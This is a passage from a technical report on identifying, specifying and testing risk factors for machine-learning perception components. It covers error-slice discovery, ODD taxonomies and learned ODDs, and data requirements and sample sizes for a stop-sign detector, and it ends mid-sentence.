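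Descriptions from a separate language or vision model can also be wrong about why the errors occur. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, give an example in which Domino described a slice of photographs of women as "man". Their method works on models that first predict named concepts, such as the size of a bird, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It groups the errors by the concepts involved, so each description comes from the model's own intermediate steps. In one case it found that a model adding two handwritten digits often read a 3 on the right as a 2. Precision at 10 on models of this type was as follows:

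| Benchmark | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The method requires someone to supply the concepts and label the training images with them, and it cannot identify a cause that is not among those concepts.

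Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Domino gets 0.62 on Waterbirds here but a perfect 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used a different set-up. *HiBug2* calls for a standard benchmark for this reason.

### From a slice to a correct hypothesis

A slice is useful to engineers only if they can describe what its images have in common and the model really does worse on images like that. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The students looked at groups of 20 images, many of which showed an object, such as a train or a giraffe, that a model had failed to detect. For each group, they described a condition in which they thought the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a second algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples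 of the model's errors.

Johnson and colleagues then searched for images that matched each description, and found at least 15 images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the object in general. 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

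Clear slices were no more reliable than confusing ones. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. This is probably because the algorithms select for errors. If a model fails on a few photographs of trains in snow but gets the rest right, an algorithm may gather the failures into a neat slice, and anyone who sees it will conclude that snow is a problem. Three students described each slice, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the slices. Testing on new data, the fourth step of the procedure, is therefore essential.

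### Small slices and many slices

Suppose a slice contains 20 images and the model gets 4 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 20%, but the true rate could be very different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model makes 4 errors on a slice of 20 images, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its error rate on that slice runs from about 8% to 42%. The true rate could be close to the model's average or far above it. With 40 errors in 200 images, the interval narrows to between 15% and 26%. *FreaAI* (2021) makes the same point about ranking slices: when two slices have equal accuracy, the larger one is stronger evidence of a problem.

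Searching through many slices increases the risk of false alarms. Suppose the model's true error rate is 5% everywhere, so no slice is weak. A slice of 20 images still has a 1.6% chance of containing 4 or more errors. An algorithm that examines 1,000 such slices will find about 16 of them by chance, and people may well think of plausible descriptions for all 16. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns of this problem in small datasets and compares several statistical corrections. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted probability of a false alarm by the number of slices. For 1,000 slices, an overall limit of 5% becomes 0.005% per slice, and a slice of 20 images would need at least 7 errors to be flagged. A slice with a true error rate of 20% would be flagged only 9% of the time.

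A better solution is to divide the data before the search. The algorithm looks for slices in one part, and the developers test the resulting descriptions on the other. According to *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), ordinary confidence intervals remain valid on the second part, however informal the search was, because the search did not use that part. The correction then only has to cover the descriptions that the developers test. With ten descriptions, 5 errors in 20 new images are enough to pass the corrected test.

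Splitting the data makes each part smaller, so real differences are easier to miss, as *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) notes. With 20 new images, the test would miss a slice with a true error rate of 20% almost two times in three. With 100, it would miss the slice about 1% of the time. A description in words helps because a team that suspects snow can photograph 100 signs in snow instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

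Held-out data become less reliable with reuse. If developers revise a description after every failed test and retest it on the same images, a false description will eventually pass by chance. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) bounds this risk. If each test has a probability p of accepting a false hypothesis, and the developers stop after s tests or k accepted hypotheses, the probability of any false acceptance is at most sᵏp. For 20 tests and 2 acceptances, p must be at most 0.000125 to keep this probability within 5%. The new images should also come from different drives or hospitals, since neighbouring frames of one video share most of their content and provide less evidence than separate images.

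### Search-based testing

Search-based testing uses a simulator or generative model to create new inputs, whereas slice discovery sorts inputs already collected. The search varies named factors and concentrates on the settings that bring the component closest to failure. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) applies this method to systems that watch a car's interior through a camera. Its simulator sets the driver's build, expression and clothing, the seat belt, the lighting, and the position of phones, luggage and a child seat. Each system had to answer fixed questions about the image, such as whether the driver was wearing a seat belt.

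The search starts with random scenes and scores the model's answers. It keeps scenes that produced poor answers or differ from the others. It then makes new scenes by changing single factors or combining two existing scenes, and repeats the process. The table compares this search with choosing scenes purely at random. A failure counts as serious if the model loses at least a fifth of a weighted score, for example by getting both the seat belt and the child seat wrong.

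| System | Any wrong answer, search / random | Serious failure, search / random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% / 71.7% | 10.5% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% / 38.2% | 15.2% / 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% / 37.2% | 20.8% / 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% / 30.0% | 14.2% / 2.3% |

The search produced serious failures up to ten times as often as random testing. These rates don't show how often a system would fail on the road, because the search targets bad scenes regardless of how common they are. For someone compiling a list of risk factors, a new kind of failure is more useful than another example of a known one, and the search didn't find many more kinds than random testing in this task. When Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failures by similarity, both methods found failures in at least 95% of the groups. The search had a clearer advantage when the systems wrote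 free descriptions of the scene. For Gemini, it found failures in 86% of the groups, compared with 24% for random testing.

Sorokin and Friedl also rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby. The lighter BMW prototype's results on the real and simulated images agreed for 89% of the features. That figure includes all the features the prototype got right on both, so it gives little idea of how many simulated failures would recur in reality. Luggage partly hidden by the seats and a black belt on a black shirt caused many of the disagreements.

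When no simulator is available, a second model can search for errors. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to ask questions about images by rewarding it when the model under test answers incorrectly.

### Defect-based testing

Defect-based testing begins with a known type of defect and looks for inputs that would expose it. In ordinary software, a tester who knows that programs often fail when they divide by zero will enter a zero. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts the idea to learned components, whose typical defects include sensitivity to noise and gaps in the conditions the data cover. Developers choose a measure related to one defect, such as the share of condition pairs present in the test set. If the result is too low, they add new data, check whether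 the component does worse on them, and then move to another defect.

Sahu and Carlan tried this on a stop-sign classifier. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original test images. The listed conditions did not include snow, and when they added artificial snow to the images, the classifier missed 32.6%. They also tested a model that marks the pixels of railway tracks and their surroundings. The test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of their chosen labels, but the weather labels did not include fog. With artificial fog, the overlap between the predicted and true areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

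Under this method, a drop in performance counts as a success, so unrealistic images can score well. Sahu and Carlan also altered images to produce combinations of internal activity that the original test set had never triggered, and the classifier then missed 98.3% of the stop signs. Such a result points to a risk factor only if images like these can occur on a road, which developers have to check separately. The snow and fog were also artificial, so the size of those performance losses is uncertain, although both conditions do occur on roads.

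### Conditions outside the data and the simulator

None of these methods can find a condition that is missing from both the available data and the simulator's range. A clustering algorithm can't form a slice of snowy images if nobody has collected any. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may miss a failure with few examples in the evaluation data, and that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete. *FailureAtlas* (2025) raises the same objection to slice discovery on fixed datasets and instead explores image generators with newly written prompts, though this search still covers only what the prompts can express.

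A simulator has similar limits, because it varies only what its developers have built in. Sorokin and Friedl's simulator has one car interior and no setting for sunglasses, so a search in it cannot show whether sunglasses cause errors. Sahu and Carlan found that fog was missing from the railway images by comparing the weather labels with the weather a train can encounter. An expert checklist makes that comparison easier, since it includes conditions that have never appeared in the data.

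## How can risk factors be written down precisely?

Experts and error searches both produce conditions in ordinary words, such as "low sun on a wet road". This condition is a risk factor for a stop-sign detector because a wet road can reflect the sun into the camera and lengthens the stopping distance. But two people sorting images by it would soon disagree about whether it includes a sun 20 degrees above the horizon, a road that is wet only in the wheel tracks, or a sun behind the car. Engineers can settle such questions by writing the condition in one of several stricter forms, which differ in what they can express and what a computer can check.

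### Tables and taxonomies

The simplest way to write down risk factors is in a table of factors and levels, like the one Hawkins drew up for the stop-sign detector. That table has a row for glare but none for the road surface, and rain can't stand in for it because a road stays wet after the rain stops. An engineer could add a row with the levels dry, damp, wet and standing water, which would raise the number of combinations of levels from 1,728 to 6,912. "Low sun on a wet road" would then mean every combination that includes a low sun angle and a wet surface.

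Conditional rules are hard to express in a table that gives each factor its own row. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, gives the example of a system that may use motorways only when it is not raining. Separate rows for road type and rain cannot express this rule, but a sentence can.

Tables from different teams may also use different names and units. A taxonomy solves this by arranging the factors in an agreed tree. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), has three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. It grew out of Khastgir's British specification, which BSI has since turned into a guide to the ISO standard. Khastgir's version puts the sun's elevation in degrees and its position (in front, behind, left or right) under environmental conditions, and a wet road under scenery, as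 a state of the road surface. Low sun on a wet road therefore combines entries from two branches.

Under ISO 34503, an ODD that includes a factor also includes everything below it in the tree. An engineer who writes only "rainfall" has therefore included cloudbursts of more than 100 mm per hour. If the system can cope only with light rain, its description needs to state the limit of 2.5 mm per hour. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, assume that unlisted factors have no effect on the system, and developers must check this assumption later.

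Some conditions fit the tree badly. Khastgir lists the sun's elevation under "day", defined as more than 2,000 lux of ambient light. At sunrise there may be only a few hundred lux, so a sun near the horizon can fall under "low-ambient lighting", which has no entry for elevation. Users may extend the taxonomy, and would need to do so to describe glare from a low sun.

### Rules that a computer can check

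OpenODD, a format that the standards body ASAM (2025) released in April 2025, makes such descriptions machine-readable. Engineers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format, with rules that include or exclude conditions. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, translate YAML descriptions of this kind into logic. In the style of their examples, an ODD that excludes low sun on a wet road might look like this:

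```
low_sun_on_wet_road:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    sun_elevation: < 10 deg
    sun_position: front
    road_surface: wet

permitted_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - permitted_roads
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - low_sun_on_wet_road
```

The car may still drive toward a low sun on a dry road, or on a wet road at noon. Excluding each factor separately would have ruled out both cases.

VeriODD passes the rules to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical statements true. If it finds none for the ODD alone, the rules contradict each other. The solver can also test a particular situation. In Rafie and colleagues' example, a parking assistant accepts spaces on a curve that are longer than 12 metres, unless the surface has snow or a puddle and the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane. Given a 13-metre space on a snow-covered shoulder, the solver finds that the statements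 cannot all be true, so the situation is outside the ODD.

A missing measurement can make this test misleading. Suppose a car has no sensor for road wetness and the software leaves the surface unspecified. The solver can then assign a dry surface and report that the rules can be satisfied. A cautious engineer would instead check whether the known facts are compatible with being outside the ODD.

### Ontologies

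An ontology also describes how things relate to one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses "taxonomy" for the parameters and their ranges and "ontology" for how the parameters affect one another, as when a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. For low sun on a wet road, an ontology would contain the sun, the road, the car and the sign, and would record that the sun is ahead of the car and that the wet surface lies between the car and the sign. It could also contain the rule that date, time and latitude determine the sun's height.

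In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) show how engineers can search such descriptions. They turned about 250,000 moments of driving in Boston and Singapore into graphs, with lanes, crossings and vehicles as nodes and relations such as "on" and "next" as links. They then searched for nine patterns, including a vehicle ahead of the car and a car entering a roundabout. About 7,000 scenes matched none of these patterns, including one that seems to show a car park. The graphs contain no data on weather or road surface, so engineers would have to add both before they could search for low sun on a wet road.

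Drawing the relations can also reveal missing factors. For a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, Werner and colleagues drew a diagram of two aircraft on a collision course. The diagram led them to add the pilot's response time to the ODD, although they then set it to zero, in line with earlier work.

### Scenarios and probability distributions

Under ISO 34503, an ODD describes only conditions, while a scenario also describes events and what road users do in those conditions. Engineers can write scenarios in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language that ASAM (2026) updated in March 2026. They can vary parameters such as speed and weather to make many versions of one scenario, and can constrain the parameters so that a single description covers a whole family of scenarios.

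For example, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 to 50 km/h with the sun 0 to 10 degrees above the horizon and less than 15 degrees to either side of the camera's line of sight. The water on the road is 0.1 to 1 mm deep. Choosing a speed of 40 km/h, a sun 5 degrees up and 10 degrees to the left, and 0.5 mm of water gives one test that a simulator can run. The ranges don't show how often such an approach happens.

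A probability distribution supplies that information. It could give the share of driving time in which low sun and a wet road occur together, such as 0.5%, and how this share changes with season and region. Werner and colleagues added a column for distributions to their ODD table, along with one for the sensor that supplies each value. They could fill in the distribution only for factors with a single constant value, because the others depended on data they had not yet collected. The distribution is therefore often finished last, although data collectors would like to have it before they start.

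### Impossible, forbidden and unlikely combinations

In practice, risk factors constrain one another, so a list of levels for each factor is not enough. How the factors constrain one another determines what an engineer may remove from the list.

A deterministic dependence between factors rules out some combinations. At noon on midsummer's day in London the sun stands about 62 degrees above the horizon, so no one can photograph a low sun there at that time. If "dark" means night and "glare" means sunlight in Hawkins's table, the three glare levels cannot occur in the dark, which removes 432 of the 1,728 cells. If glare includes oncoming headlights, all 432 cells are possible and some are common, so an engineer has to define the levels before deleting any cells.

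Designers exclude other combinations purely by choice. ISO gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 km/h on a dry day but only 40 km/h in rain. A car driving at 70 km/h can still meet rain when a shower starts. ISO recommends testing inside, across and beyond the boundary of the ODD, so the test plan should keep these combinations even though they fall outside the ODD.

A statistical dependence makes a combination more or less likely without ruling it out. Rain clouds usually hide the sun, which makes low sun on a wet road less likely. In winter, though, roads are often wet and the sun is low for more of the day, which makes the combination more likely. Only measurements can show which effect is stronger. Engineers can also easily mistake a rare combination for an impossible one. If a combination has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 independent images has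 a 37% chance of containing no example of it. An engineer should therefore exclude a combination only for a physical or logical reason, never because it is missing from the data.

### Where to cut the levels

Levels that are too coarse hide differences within a cell. Khastgir's suggested band for heavy rain runs from 7.6 to 50 mm per hour, so a dataset could fill it with images taken at 8 mm per hour and contain none near 50. A wide level can also hide a high error rate at one end. If a detector misses 20% of signs when the sun is below 5 degrees and 2% when it is between 5 and 30 degrees, it misses only 5% overall on images spread evenly over a single "low sun" level from 0 to 30 degrees.

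Dividing risk factors into levels that are too fine leaves too few images for each combination of levels. Three levels of sun elevation, four directions and two road surfaces make 24 combinations, so 10,000 images spread evenly give about 417 for each. With 18 levels of elevation, 12 directions and five surfaces, there are 1,080 combinations and about nine images for each. If a detector makes no mistakes on 417 images, its error rate is below about 0.7% at 95% confidence, but if it makes none on nine images, the error rate could still be as high as 28%.

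Measurement precision also limits how fine the levels can be, because levels finer than that would sort images by measurement noise. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires engineers to state the period and area over which they average it. The best boundaries between levels are where the component's errors or the vehicle's behaviour change, as in Li and colleagues' experiments on detectors in fog. Engineers can find those boundaries only after testing a model, so the first set of levels is a guess that they will need to revise.

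### Learning the ODD from data

Christensen and colleagues construct the ODD from recorded operating conditions, without using levels. Each condition is a point with one coordinate per factor. For example, low sun on a wet road could be the point (5 degrees up, 10 degrees to the left, 0.5 mm of water).

1. **Choose anchor points.** The method starts with recordings that belong inside the ODD, sets some aside for later, and merges near-identical copies. The remaining points are the anchors.
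2. **Give each anchor a local affinity.** This is a number that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance: aᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²). Here xₖ is the value of factor k at the point in question, xᵢₖ is its value at anchor i, and wᵢₖ is a width. Anchors with close neighbours get large widths and isolated anchors get small ones.
3. **Combine the affinities.** The affinity of a point is a(x) = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ(x)), one minus the product of the shortfalls. If two anchors give a point 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give practically nothing, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Adding them would give 1.1, but this rule can never exceed 1.
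4. **Correct for known outside points.** Engineers may know of conditions that are not part of the ODD. The method finds the outside point with the highest affinity, shrinks the anchor that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every outside point is below a chosen limit.
5. **Set a threshold.** A point is inside the ODD if its affinity reaches the threshold. The recordings set aside in the first step determine the threshold, so that the ODD wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar recordings in future.

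Suppose the point with an affinity of 0.8 is a known outside point. If each correction halves one anchor's squared widths, it also squares that anchor's affinity. The first correction turns 0.6 into 0.36 and reduces the total to 1 − 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. The second turns 0.5 into 0.25 and reduces the total to 0.52. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends, but the process guarantees nothing about outside conditions that nobody supplied.

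Merging copies raises the problem of levels again. If the merging distance is larger than the precision of the recordings, it joins conditions that really differ. If it is too small, repeated records remain and distort the widths. In one test, duplicates reduced the overlap with the region that the method had found without them to 0.685, and merging restored it to 0.936. (Overlap here means the shared area divided by the combined area.)

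### Results on synthetic shapes and aircraft data

Christensen and colleagues first tried the method on shapes whose true boundaries they knew. They compared it with one-class methods, which learn a region only from examples inside it, and with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the anchors. The scores below measure how well each method ranked inside points above outside ones, where 1 is perfect. Each test used 1,000 anchors.

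| Method | Half-plane | Ring | Two discs | Curved band | Five-dimensional shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-based ODD | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

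The Gaussian mixture, an older method that describes the data as a few overlapping clouds, did better on every shape. Christensen and colleagues don't claim that their method is the most accurate, but they argue that it helps in certification because it gives the same region whatever the order of the data and comes with a guarantee at known outside points.

The convex hull does badly on the two discs because it includes everything between them. Convex polytopes, which are convex regions bounded by flat faces, have the same weakness. If a system may drive into a low sun on a dry road and under a high sun on a wet road, a convex region that contains both conditions also contains damp roads with the sun at a middling height. An expert can avoid this by joining several polytopes, and Christensen and colleagues consider polytopes suitable for ODDs that experts write by hand.

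Their own method loses accuracy when factors depend on one another, because it sets the width separately for each factor. With 1,000 anchors, its overlap with the true region was 0.916 for a narrow band parallel to an axis, but 0.808 and 0.744 for two bands in which one factor rose with the other. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the outside points in the five-dimensional test. With thresholds set from held-out data, it accepted at most 6.4% of outside points in that test and in tests on two other shapes.

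The aviation test used two simplified collision avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and another that advises them to turn. Christensen and colleagues built an ODD for each from recorded states and tested it on a million points, some outside the known ODD. They set the threshold to exclude at most 10% of valid states like the recorded ones.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
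|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Accepted points that were truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
| Truly inside points that it accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The learned ODDs hardly ever accepted an invalid point, but they rejected 41% and 54% of the valid ones. The 10% limit applies only to states similar to the recorded ones, and many test points came from parts of the known ODD that the recordings didn't cover. The known ODDs in this test are also simple enough to describe exactly in a short table, because they consist of a range for each factor, with no relations between factors.

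Christensen and colleagues also tested the kernel-based ODD on a shape that suits it better, a region with a hole in it. They made the hole by removing the vertical system's data where the other aircraft is within 300 feet of altitude and eight seconds of its closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from the hole. The kernel-based ODD wrongly accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% once it had outside points from the hole.

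### Valid conditions that nobody recorded

An ODD learned from past data excludes valid conditions that the data do not contain. For example, a fleet that has driven only in summer would produce an ODD without low winter sun. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They describe the method as conservative where data are sparse, and attribute the rejected aviation points to gaps in the recordings rather than errors in the reconstruction.

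They also prove that the learned region approaches the true one as the number of anchors grows. This does not answer the objection, because the proof assumes that the anchors come evenly from the whole of the true region, and the anchors in their own tests did not. At the lowest threshold they tested, 5,000 anchors for the vertical system recovered 63.3% of the valid points, and using all 622,110 anchors from the same source left that figure unchanged, so the extra data did not fill the gaps.

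Excluding a condition from the ODD is not always the cautious choice either. A car can usually stay parked in excluded conditions, but a collision warning system that switches off in an unfamiliar encounter leaves the pilots without its advice. Including an unsafe condition may be worse. Christensen and colleagues point out that unsafe conditions stay inside the learned ODD if they appear in the recordings. Ten thousand images of low sun on wet roads would place that condition firmly inside, even if the detector missed the sign in most of them.

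The objection therefore rules out using the method to decide where a system may operate. It is a much weaker objection to using the method to map where data exist, and Christensen and colleagues want the method to supplement expert ODDs rather than replace them. Conditions inside the experts' ODD but outside the learned one are good candidates for the next round of data collection.

### What a data collector can do with each form

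| Form | Use in collecting data |
|---|---|
| Table of factors and levels | Count the images in each cell and look for examples to fill the empty ones |
| Taxonomy | Label recordings from different teams with the same names and units, then combine them |
| Machine-readable rules | Sort new recordings automatically into those inside and outside the ODD |
| Ontology | Search for arrangements, such as a sign beyond a wet stretch of road with the sun behind it, and drop impossible requests |
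| Scenario with ranges | Stage or simulate particular runs |
| Probability distribution | Estimate how much ordinary driving will produce enough examples |
| Region learned from data | Find permitted conditions that are far from any recording |

A team will usually need more than one of these descriptions. Suppose it wants ten hours of data with low sun on wet roads, and this condition makes up 0.5% of driving time in the distribution. Collecting that much through ordinary driving would take about 2,000 hours, so the team would do better to use the scenario's ranges and send cars out towards the sunset after rain.

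## How do risk factors become requirements on data?

Once engineers have described the conditions precisely, they still have to decide how well the detector must work in them and how many images that will take. They record these decisions as data requirements, which are checkable statements of what a dataset must contain. Hawkins derives five data requirements for the stop-sign detector, starting from what the vehicle needs. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to explain AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. A team that follows AMLAS builds a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

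### From missed signs to a required score

Safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From the number of signs on such a drive, they calculate the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they also work out in how many frames the detector must find it. The vehicle's top speed and its worst braking performance determine how early that must happen. The result is three safety requirements:

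- **SR1:** the detector finds stop signs on the vehicle's path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, the detector reports one in fewer than 1% of frames.
- **SR3:** the detector places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 95% in SR1 could apply to each approach to a sign or to all frames taken together. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 180 frames at 30 frames per second. Under the first reading, the detector may fail in up to nine of those frames. Under the second, it could pass even if it missed the same one sign in twenty in every frame. Paterson and colleagues write "any stop sign", which suggests the first, stricter reading, while Hawkins writes only "stop signs". SR2 allows a 1% error rate, which at 30 frames per second means 18 false stop signs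 a minute that later software has to filter out.

Developers need a score they can calculate from labelled images, so Hawkins translates all three into one machine learning requirement, MLR1, which is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A detector attaches a confidence to every box it draws, and a box is correct if it overlaps the labelled box closely enough. Accepting boxes with lower confidence finds more of the real signs but also lets in more false ones. Average precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall (the share of real signs found). A perfect detector scores 1. A second requirement, MLR2, extends the same score to all the levels in the factor table.

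Meeting MLR1 does not guarantee meeting SR1. For example, a detector could find 90% of signs with no false alarms and miss the rest at any confidence threshold. Its average precision would be 0.90, which meets MLR1, but it would fall short of the 95% in SR1.

The link to SR3 is also weak. Hawkins proposes to show that a box poor enough to violate MLR1 also violates the 1.2-metre limit. For the safety argument, Hawkins would have to show the reverse, that a detector meeting MLR1 stays within 1.2 metres. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a 75-centimetre sign at 80 metres is about five pixels across. A box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall still overlaps the true one by 70%, which many benchmarks count as correct. Software that estimated the sign's distance from the size of that box would place the sign 13 metres too close.

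Paterson and colleagues give two ways to check a translation of this kind: experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose detector meets the machine learning requirements. A simulation of a detector that only just meets MLR1 would be more likely to expose these problems.

### The five data requirements

The example dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The developers keep a fifth of each class for internal testing, then compare the dataset with five requirements covering four properties. Relevance means the images match the vehicle and the roads it will use. Accuracy concerns the labels, and balance concerns the number of images per class. Completeness means all the listed conditions appear in the dataset.

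| Requirement | Property | What the dataset must contain | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Relevance | Images like those from the vehicle's own camera | A different camera, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2 | Relevance | Only signs found on UK roads | Some German signs that the UK does not use, which the team removed |
| DR3 | Accuracy | Boxes around the whole sign, even where something hides part of it | Trained labellers, with checks on random samples |
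| DR4 | Balance | The same number of images for every UK sign | Too few wildlife warnings, which the team merged into one class, and too many speed limits, which it thinned out |
| DR5 | Completeness | Every viable combination of factor levels | Too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones |

The German images weaken the argument more than the table suggests. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, use a dataset of only German signs as their example of data that would not be relevant to UK roads. Removing the foreign signs satisfies the wording of DR2, but signs that exist only in the UK still have no images, so the dataset cannot meet DR4. Germans also drive on the right, so signs usually appear in a different part of the picture. German images are reasonable evidence about stop signs, because both countries use a red octagon with the word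 STOP, but they are poor evidence about the full set of British signs.

The team used generative AI to produce the missing images with rain, as well as images with glare, and used simple mathematical models to produce fog. People then checked random samples of the generated images for relevance and accuracy. Heavy rain occurs in 432 of the 1,728 cells, so the argument for a quarter of the cells depends on how good the generator is. Human inspection can catch images that look wrong, but a detector may react to details that people ignore, such as the exact texture of the streaks or the blur from a drop on the lens. If the same generator supplies the training and test images, a good result may only show that the detector has learned to handle that generator's images.

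The team could test the generator on light rain, because it has real photographs of light rain for comparison. It could generate images of light rain and measure the detector's error rates on the generated and real images. If the rates differ, there is little reason to trust the generated images of heavy rain.

### Which combinations are viable?

The reported check on DR5 found a shortage in one level of one factor, but DR5 is about combinations of levels. Four well-chosen images could include all 21 levels of the six factors, while including every combination takes at least 1,728 images.

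Hawkins also requires the features to be present for every class of sign, which multiplies the number of cells by 43 to give 74,304. The dataset has 52,000 images, so at least 22,304 cells, or 30%, must be empty. If the classes were equal in size, as DR4 requires, each would have about 1,209 images for its 1,728 cells. The dataset can therefore meet DR5 only if a large share of the combinations are not "viable".

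Ruling out sun glare at night is easy to defend and leaves 1,296 cells per class. Over 43 classes that is 55,728 cells, still more than the number of images. Also ruling out glare in dense fog would bring the total below 52,000, with 1,080 cells per class and 46,440 overall. A team would be making this second exclusion mainly to reduce the count, and it is doubtful because a low sun can shine over a shallow bank of dense fog.

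A team that decides which combinations are viable after counting its images can meet DR5 with almost any dataset, so it should settle the exclusions beforehand. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to ensure when there are many combinations. A team can instead choose a weaker requirement, such as having every pair of levels appear together somewhere in the data.

### How much haze the detector could take

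In the example, the developers train many candidate models, keep those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test images, and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team build a separate verification set. They add images that show the extremes of each factor and images that combine factors in ways human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

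Fog is particularly hard for the vehicle's sensors, so the verification team looks for the amount of fog at which the model fails. It uses DeepCert, which combines the network with a mathematical model of haze of strength ε. DeepCert can prove that, for every image in the verification set, no haze weaker than a given ε causes a misclassification. The proof covers only those images and that model of haze, and a different method has to verify the position of the boxes. The chosen detector's mean average precision stayed at 0.90 or above up to a haze strength of 0.5.

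Paterson and colleagues call their plot of this result illustrative. They add that 0.5 supports the robustness requirement only if it exceeds the level expected in normal operation. MLR2 covers fog up to the level "high", so someone has to determine which ε value corresponds to high fog. If that value is 0.7, the detector fails MLR2. The team could then collect more data, change the design, or, as Hawkins suggests, restrict the vehicle to lighter fog.

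### How many test images a cell needs

One image per cell would satisfy DR5 but would say almost nothing about the error rate in that cell. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in a cell. A detector that finds exactly 95% has a probability of 0.95ⁿ of making no mistake on n independent images. The team needs this probability to be at most 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

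Each cell therefore needs 59 images with no misses. The 1,728 cells together need 101,952 images, about twice the size of the whole dataset and ten times the size of its internal test set.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good detectors. One that finds 99% of signs in every cell has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 images without a miss, so it would fail in about 770 of the 1,728 cells. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but takes more images:

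| Misses allowed | Images per cell | Images for 1,728 cells | Chance that a 99% detector passes in a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 101,952 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 160,704 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 214,272 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 312,768 | 96% |

These figures give 95% confidence in each cell separately. To have 95% confidence in all 1,728 results at once, the team could apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the number of images required per cell, with no misses, from 59 to 204.

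Collecting examples of a rare condition from ordinary driving takes many frames. If a condition occurs in 1 frame in 10,000, it takes about 590,000 frames on average to collect 59 examples, and about 720,000 to have a 95% chance of collecting that many, even if the examples occur independently. At 30 frames per second, 590,000 frames is only five and a half hours of driving, but all 59 examples could come from two seconds of a single approach to one sign.

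### Why frames are not independent

Two neighbouring frames show the same sign, behind the same hedge, in the same rain, so the second adds little evidence. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. For m frames from each of k approaches, it is

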